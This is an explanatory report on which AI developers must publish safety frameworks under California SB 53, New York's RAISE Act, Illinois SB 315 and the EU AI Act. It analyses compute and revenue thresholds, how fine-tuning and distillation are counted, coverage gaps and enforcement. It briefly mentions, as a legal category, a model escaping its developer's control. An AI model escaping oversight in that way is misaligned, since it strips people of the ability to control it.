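# Which AI developers fall outside mandatory safety framework laws, and why

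## Who must publish a safety framework under the US state laws

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it identifies, assesses and limits the catastrophic risks of its most capable models. The largest developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily. California, New York and Illinois have since made them compulsory for some developers, and the European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty in a different way. Each law applies mainly based on the computing power used to train a model, and the three state laws also consider annual revenue. A company can therefore train a very large model without having to publish a safety framework.

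Computers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, using large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). All three states set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, would need about 3,200 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days running nonstop at that rate, and real training runs fall well short of peak speed.

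The first of these laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. It added a chapter called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to the state's Business and Professions Code. The chapter took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois later copied most of its definitions.

Catastrophic risk, the central term, has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault,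 extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. A chatbot that harmed thousands of people over a year by giving them bad medical advice would not pose a catastrophic risk in this sense.

Section 22757.12 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a developer would judge a model capable of catastrophic harm, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The developer decides what to say about each topic, so a framework with generous thresholds and light mitigations would seem to satisfy the section as long as it addresses the whole list. The framework is binding because the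 same sentence of the statute also requires the developer to comply with it.

### The compute test

Under section 22757.11, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and adapt to a wide range of tasks, so even a very large model built only to predict protein shapes would probably not qualify. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The definition includes computing power the person intends to use, so a company becomes a frontier developer on the day it begins a training run planned to pass 10^26 operations.

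The count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller, more specialised set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material modification. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and then 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. The definition does not mention failed experiments or the computation spent running another model to generate training data. On the natural reading, neither counts, because neither trains the model in question.

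It is hard to tell whether the laws cover a firm that further trains another firm's open model, one whose weights anyone can download. The definition of a frontier model counts "the original training run" without specifying who ran it, but the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". When another company ran the original training, that run can therefore count toward the first definition but not the second.

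A start-up might use 10^24 operations to fine-tune a base model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If the base model's operations count toward the start-up's total, the start-up is a frontier developer, and so is every hobbyist who fine-tunes a large open model. If only its own computing counts, it is far below the threshold. The second reading looks better because it gives the words about the person's own use a purpose and fits the legislature's finding that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It isn't certain, though, because those words could instead be there to include training runs that are still under way.

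Oddly, the own-computing reading can also leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. If one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 3 × 10^25, the result passes 10^26 and is a frontier model, but neither company has used enough computing to be a frontier developer, so nobody owes any duty for it. The choice of reading matters most for big companies that do little training of their own. If the original model's computing counted toward the total of a company that fine-tuned it, a start-up would take on only the light duties of a small frontier developer, while a software group with billions in sales that fine-tuned a large open model would have to publish a safety framework.

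### The revenue test

Frontier developers have some duties, but only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. This threshold counts all revenue worldwide, since the definition does not limit it to AI products or to sales in California.

An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. A research laboratory inside a large technology group therefore counts the whole group's revenue, even if the laboratory sells nothing. If one person controls both a retail chain and an AI company, the retailer's revenue counts too. A fund or a cloud provider can invest billions in a developer without its own revenue being counted, unless the investment amounts to control,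 a word that the chapter does not define. The investment itself does not count either, because money from shareholders is not revenue in the ordinary accounting sense, so a laboratory that has raised $5 billion and sold nothing has no revenue of its own to count.

The revenue test counts only the preceding calendar year. Consider a developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations in 2026, launches its first product in January 2027 and takes in $2 billion by December. It owes no framework in 2027 because it had no revenue in 2026. On January 1, 2028 it becomes a large frontier developer, and since California's chapter has no grace period, the framework is due that day. The duty can begin anywhere from a day to almost a year after a developer's revenue passes $500 million, depending on when in the year that happens. The rule also means that a shrinking company remains a large frontier developer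 for a year after its revenue drops.

### What each tier owes

The tests produce three tiers. The duties below come from the chapter and from the whistleblower provisions that SB 53 added to California's Labor Code, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial full copy.

| Duty in California | Outside the law (no model above 10^26) | Frontier developer (above 10^26, revenue $500 million or less) | Large frontier developer (above both lines) |
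|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | None | Write, publish, follow and review yearly; publish material changes with reasons within 30 days |
| Transparency report on release | None | Seven basic facts about the model | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
| Critical safety incidents | None | Report to the state within 15 days; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The same |
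| Risks from internal use | None | None | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
| False statements | No rule in this act | No materially false statement about catastrophic risk | The same, and none about compliance with its framework |
| Staff who work on safety incidents | No protection in this act | No retaliation for reporting serious danger; notice of rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
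| Civil penalty under section 22757.15 | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The middle tier's transparency report gives only the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items covers the model's dangers. A developer can include the report in a system card or model card, the longer technical document that companies often issue with a new model.

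A developer must publish the report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, which means making the model available to a third party for purposes other than mainly development or evaluation. Publishing the weights online or selling access counts as deployment, but using a model only in-house does not. So a frontier developer with little revenue can train a model above the compute threshold, use it intensively for its own research, and publish nothing. A large frontier developer that did the same would still need a framework, because that duty applies to the company whether or not it deploys a model.

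A smaller gap concerns modified models. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Middle-tier developers must also make new disclosures for substantially modified models, but they have no framework, so outsiders have no written standard to check them against.

The civil penalties in Section 22757.15 apply only to large frontier developers, although the legislative counsel's digest, the summary printed at the head of the bill, describes a penalty for noncompliance with the act in general. The section's four grounds for a penalty are a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident, and a breach of the developer's own framework, and only the Attorney General can sue. A small frontier developer that skipped its transparency report or concealed an incident would break the law but face no penalty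 under that section. Elsewhere, the act lets an employee who suffers retaliation sue any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and a judge can award attorney's fees to a successful plaintiff.

### What New York and Illinois copy and change

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 differed considerably from California's law. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, and it also attached a cost condition to the 10^26 threshold. It had a second category of frontier model for those made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Law firms' summaries have since disagreed on whether the law still includes the cost condition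 and the distillation clause.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, bill S8828, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a new one. Section 1420 of the new article defines a frontier model only by training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer only by revenue, with a threshold of $500 million. The wording follows California's almost exactly. A model distilled from a frontier model counts in New York only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. The dates of the act and its amendments are harder to establish. The reference list of AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) dates the governor's signing announcement for the original act to December 2025, and law-firm notices that the amendments were final to April 2026. This is a weak source, but it is consistent with the bill's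 commencement clause. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The third state law is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the 10^26 and $500 million figures, the affiliate rule, the definition of catastrophic risk and the ten framework topics. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and omits California's reference to what that person has used or intends to use. This makes it slightly easier to argue that someone who modifies an open model inherits the original model's compute count, though the point remains arguable.

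The laws differ mainly in what happens to a company once they cover it. The Illinois entries on penalties, staff protections and the lack of a research exemption are based on the engrossed bill, which preceded the enacted act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework due | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
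| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later |
| Registration of large frontier developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty (large frontier developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
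| Protection for staff who report danger | Yes | None in the article | Yes |
| Exemption for academic research | No | Yes, for accredited New York institutions | No |

Registration may prove the most useful addition for working out who falls under these laws. Large frontier developers will have to file a statement with an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, and with the Illinois emergency management agency, naming their owners and contacts and paying a share of the administrative cost. Both states must publish a list of the companies that have filed. California has no such register, so outsiders there have to guess from estimates of training compute and press reports of revenue. The lists will show which companies regard themselves as above both the compute and revenue thresholds, but will leave out small frontier developers, which don't have to file.

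New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a New York research computing consortium. An independent non-profit laboratory doesn't qualify, nor does a university in another state whose model operates in New York. The exemption could matter because gross revenue probably includes tuition and hospital income, in which case a large private university would exceed the $500 million revenue threshold without selling any AI. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill has no equivalent exemption, but it does widen one exception, so that sharing a model mainly for research does not count as deploying it and does not trigger a transparency report.

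Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) places Illinois's registration and whistleblower duties in January 2027 and its framework and audit duties in January 2028. The act gives no 2028 date for the duty to publish a transparency report, so the text implies that this duty begins in 2027 with the rest of the act. A large frontier developer that releases a model that year would have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though in practice the developer would already have one for California.

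Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models operate in those states anyway. That is roughly right for companies above both thresholds, which will have to meet the strictest version of each duty. Because the three definitions match, a developer below California's thresholds is also below the other two states', apart from a few edge cases, so the two later laws have hardly changed which companies must publish a framework.

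### The yearly review of the definitions

California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation might then be necessary. Section 22757.14 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the evidence and recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department can only make recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass a new act to change the thresholds.

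The section gives the department a goal for each definition, and the term "large frontier developer" should apply to "well-resourced" frontier developers. Revenue is a rough measure of resources that works for an established company but not for a laboratory with billions from investors and no customers. The department could therefore recommend a different measure without departing from the law's stated purpose. The review could also narrow the law by raising the compute threshold as the frontier advances, so that the definition applies only to models at the frontier.

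The department has to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and to hear from academics, industry and open-source developers. It should prefer definitions that let a company know before training starts whether it will fall under the law, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. The present tests do fairly well on advance notice and simplicity, because a company knows how much computing it plans to use, and on January 1 it knows last year's revenue. They are hard for outsiders to verify, because a private company need not publish either figure.

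The department does not appear to have released its first review by early December 2026. On November 18, Newsom separately presented recommendations from an expert group he had convened by executive order in September, which included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the group wants the state to set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing through training and deployment, have the power to order an emergency shutdown, and cap the use of AI to design its successors. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, described the package as an attempt to close a gap in federal oversight. If a bill kept the phrase "all AI companies," it would cover a far wider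 group than SB 53 does. For now these are recommendations, and the tiers remain as the legislature wrote them in 2025.

### Federal law and the courts

A federal statute could override these state laws, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress had passed no such statute by early December 2026. It came closest with a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation and that industry, state and privacy representatives still disagreed about what it should do.

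The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for a minimally burdensome national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute, and quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, arguing that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law.

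No court appears to have ruled against any of the three frontier laws. The closest thing to a test was in Colorado, where Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over a 2024 AI act. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before a judge decided anything, so the administration's legal theory remains untested. This suggests that a lawsuit can push a legislature to change a law even without a ruling, and California, New York and Illinois could in principle face the same pressure.

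The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, could limit these state laws. Its sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June 2026 draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the bill introduced on July 23 as covering only developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The three state laws cover those subjects, and lawyers could dispute whether "new" exempts laws already enacted.

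On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would make the bill's pre-emption clause a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal act would survive and weaker ones would be pre-empted. The full text was not yet public at the end of November. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, with at least 259 House seats according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That improves the odds of a floor over a ceiling, but the president still has to sign the bill. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects pressure for a frontier-safety law but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

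For developers now outside the state laws, the most important feature of a federal bill would be whether it includes a revenue test. The firm reports bipartisan support for requiring frontier developers to have a risk-based framework. If Congress based that requirement on training compute alone, a laboratory with no revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would need a framework that no state currently requires of it.

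## How the EU AI Act decides which models carry systemic risk

Unlike the state laws, which classify companies, the European Union's AI Act classifies models. A developer has the Act's heaviest duties for AI models when one of its models is classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The classification depends mainly on training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the developer's revenue does not affect it.

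The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces them through its AI Office. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain whom the Commission considers covered. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

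A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's rule of thumb is that such a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech would meet that rule of thumb but fall outside the definition, because it can perform only one task.

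Every provider of a general-purpose model needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, and most also need technical documentation. Article 55 of the current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

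Systemic risk is a much broader term than California's catastrophic risk. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or that the harm come from a single incident. The chatbot that gives bad medical advice falls outside California's definition but could pose a systemic risk in Europe.

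### The presumption above 10^25 operations

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". These are hard to establish directly, so under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to have them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, unless its provider shows otherwise.

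The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. Because developers reserve computing power before a big training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25. The notice can therefore arrive months before the model is finished. It must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking its compute during and after training.

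Along with the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risk. The provider carries the burden of proof. The European Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the tools it will use. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A provider can't rely on its safeguards to make the case, since in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they address.

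The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision and hears its reply.

The Commission treats high-impact capabilities as a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve, while the 10^25 threshold stays where legislators set it. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations might have been among the most advanced in 2023 but is very unlikely to be now. Rebuttal should therefore get easier each year for models just above the threshold, but providers still have to assemble evidence for each model, under a provision that treats success as exceptional.

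### Designation by the Commission

A model below 10^25 operations can still end up in the class. Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models that the presumption catches. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria that the Commission has to take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
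- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as estimated cost, training time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
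- the number of registered end users

A model need not score highly on every criterion, because the decision rests on an overall assessment (*Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble). A developer that matched the leading models using 6 × 10^24 training operations could therefore come under the same duties as one that used ten times as many. So could the developer of a less capable model with an enormous number of users. The Commission's research centre has commissioned outside work on the user criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

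Only the Commission can designate a model. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, 60 experts who advise it. Article 52(4) (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*) also lets the Commission amend the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that it can adopt itself. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain that the provider has broken the rules, but this separate procedure does not oblige the Commission to consider designation.

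For a designated model, the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons. If a provider passes 10^25 operations without notifying the Commission, Article 52(1), as set out in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, allows the Commission to designate the model anyway. The duties then run instead from the day the model met the condition for systemic risk, and the Commission may fine the provider for failing to notify it.

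The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold as of early December 2026. On August 31 it designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. As the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* explains, that law also requires companies to assess "systemic risks", but there the term covers things like illegal content and effects on minors and elections. The designation does not change the status of OpenAI's models under the AI Act.

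### How the Commission counts training compute

One of the European Commission's two methods for estimating compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. Suppose a company uses 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the Commission rates at 989 trillion operations a second each, and runs them at half that speed on average. It would pass 10^25 operations after about 47 days and the American threshold after about 15 months.

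For a standard dense language model, a developer can instead estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model reads). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the 10^25 threshold.

A provider generally counts all the computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training (the first, largest training run), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that another model wrote). Computing used to generate synthetic data counts if the data is not publicly accessible, even for examples the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computing for all 100. If the developer in the earlier example used 2 × 10^24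 operations to generate private training data, its total would rise to 1.1 × 10^25 and it would have to notify the Commission. California's definition, on its natural reading, does not include the computing used to generate synthetic data.

Several kinds of computing do not count toward the threshold: generating publicly accessible synthetic data, running evaluations and other diagnostic tests, failed experiments, exploratory research whose only result was what the staff learned, and training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. The most consequential exclusion is in distillation, where the student model's provider leaves out the computing used to train the teacher. If a company uses 10^24 operations to generate private answers from a teacher that took 5 × 10^25 to train, then 4 × 10^24 to train a student on those answers, the student's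 total is 5 × 10^24. That is half the 10^25 threshold, even if most of the student's ability comes from the teacher.

Estimates of training compute need only be accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10^25, so providers will probably never notify the Commission of some models slightly above the 10^25 threshold. The Commission asks providers to document their assumptions, which it can check if it requests them later.

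The Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, not with any small experimental runs before it. Any further development by the same provider, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. If a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and uses another 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning for an updated version, the Commission counts one model at 1.1 × 10^25. A developer could object that the Act's preamble describes cumulative compute as covering work done "prior to deployment", but the Commission tells providers to track the total over the model's entire life.

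### When one firm modifies another firm's model

California's definitions don't specify whether a company that further trains another company's model must count the original model's compute as its own. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a provider in its own right only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

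If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model carries systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

| Original model | Modifier's threshold | Modifier's own compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26, systemic risk | 10^26 | 10^24 | Not a provider |
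| 3 × 10^25, systemic risk | 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| 6 × 10^24, no systemic risk | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Provider of an ordinary general-purpose model (total 9 × 10^24) |
| 6 × 10^24, no systemic risk | 2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | Provider of a model presumed to carry systemic risk (total 1.1 × 10^25) |
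| 9 × 10^24, no systemic risk | 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | Not a provider, although the total is 1.1 × 10^25 |

The start-up in the top row, whose position in California was unclear, is a hundred times below the threshold in Europe. Almost everyone else who fine-tunes a large open model is also below it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications qualify today and calls the test forward-looking.

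A company that modifies a model faces a much lower threshold for becoming a provider if it doesn't know how much compute went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations, a company that knows this can use up to 10^26 on its changes before it becomes a provider, about 30 times as much as a company that can't estimate the figure. Firms that heavily modify a large model have good reason to work out its compute, and they can use the Commission's two formulas to do it.

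The bottom row shows a gap much like the one in California. The modified model has passed 10^25 operations, because a provider that builds on existing weights must count the compute used to train them. But the modifier used less than a third of the original compute, so under the indicative test it is not a provider, and the original developer's model is still below the threshold. The Commission could close the gap by designation, or by finding the change significant even though it falls below the one-third mark, but it would first have to learn that the model exists.

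Modifiers that cross the threshold need to document only the modification. But if the modified model carries systemic risk, they must meet the notification requirement and the Article 55 duties, like any other provider of such a model.

### Which developers count as providers

The Act binds providers, meaning anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. This applies wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A provider can place a model on the market by selling access through an API, posting the weights for download, putting the model in a chatbot or copying it onto a customer's servers. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

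A developer can stay outside the Act by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. If a customer then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the customer becomes the model's provider and takes on the duties. The Act also applies only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even if free of charge, which leaves some room to argue about whether it covers models from universities and non-profit institutes.

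It is harder to say whether the Act covers a model used only inside the developer's own company. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models that a provider uses only internally, in processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk don't qualify, so a company that uses one in its own European offices can't rely on the exception. But a laboratory that runs such a model only in California, for its own researchers, has probably not placed it on the EU market and is probably not a provider under the Act.

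Within that market limit, the EU rules are much broader than the American ones. A laboratory might have billions from investors but no sales, train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and post its weights online. California would not require a safety framework from it, but the EU would impose every duty in Article 55. The European Commission notes that the open-source exemption spares providers of free and open models some documentation, but does not apply to models with systemic risk.

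### The framework under the Code of Practice

The safety framework comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Article 55 doesn't mention one. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the code's signatories. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the safety and security chapter is aimed at models with systemic risk.

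A signatory to that chapter writes a safety framework, which the Code calls a Safety and Security Framework. It covers the company's internal organisation as well as its tests and thresholds. For instance, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must describe who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work.

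The signatory gives its framework to the AI Office but does not have to publish it in full. Where publication would help to assess or reduce systemic risk, a summary is enough. California, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks on their websites. A company could meet its European duties with a detailed framework that the public has never seen, so the lack of a public document is poor evidence that the company has ignored EU law.

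Providers may also refuse to sign the Code. They then have to show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares their measures with the Code's. They can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine in recognition of their commitments. This is a fair incentive to sign, but the Code is not a legal safe harbour. Only compliance with harmonised standards, the EU's official technical standards, creates a presumption that a provider complies with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

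### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties carried no penalties in their first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order providers to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the European system, revenue affects only the penalties. The maximum fine is €15 million for any provider with turnover up to €500 million, including one with no sales. By contrast, the civil penalties in the three state laws do not apply to frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

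The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that technical compliance dialogues are its first tool of choice and that it keeps formal powers for cases where they fail. It also reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, considers it difficult to predict how the AI Office will use the formal powers.

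The Commission sent formal requests for information within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to August 24. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation and went to developers the Commission has not named, while another went to more than 30 companies that had published no summary of their training data. Arab48, however, reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. Mondaq's account is more specific and so more likely to be right. If it is, the figure of 30 counts companies that had not met a copyright-related requirement, and is little evidence about systemic risk.

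Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one pre-training run as the same model, so the later deadline could arguably also apply to an updated version released in 2026 but built on an older run. The guidelines support this reading because they apply the transition to these earlier models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

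### Whether to move the 10^25 line

Even before the duties applied, governments and researchers wanted the threshold raised or otherwise revised. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebuttal. The two governments mainly wanted fewer firms regulated, while the researchers wanted a threshold that tracked the technology, so their agreement on revision does not extend to what should replace the present figure.

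The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, without reopening the whole Act. Article 51(3) requires it to do so "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, but leaves the Commission to judge when that is. It planned to brief member states in September 2025. In February 2026, an internal note made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission had still not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

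The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package known as the Digital Omnibus, mostly to delay other duties. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates the amendments up to July 27, still sets the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act since.

The three US states and South Korea all set their compute thresholds at 10^26 operations. South Korea's figure comes from a decree under its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. At present, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk in Europe but falls below the threshold in the other four places. The EU would have matched them if the Commission had raised its figure to 10^26.

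Raising the threshold would mainly shift the burden of proof from providers to the Commission. A provider above the threshold must convince the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced, whereas for a model below it, the Commission must show under Annex XIII that the model matches the most advanced ones, using information it may first have to request. Many firms would no longer have to submit a notification and a rebuttal for models that are no longer near the frontier. But capable models between the old and new thresholds would be covered only if the Commission designated them, a power it has apparently never used and whose criteria it has treated as a low priority.

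## The case for sparing smaller developers

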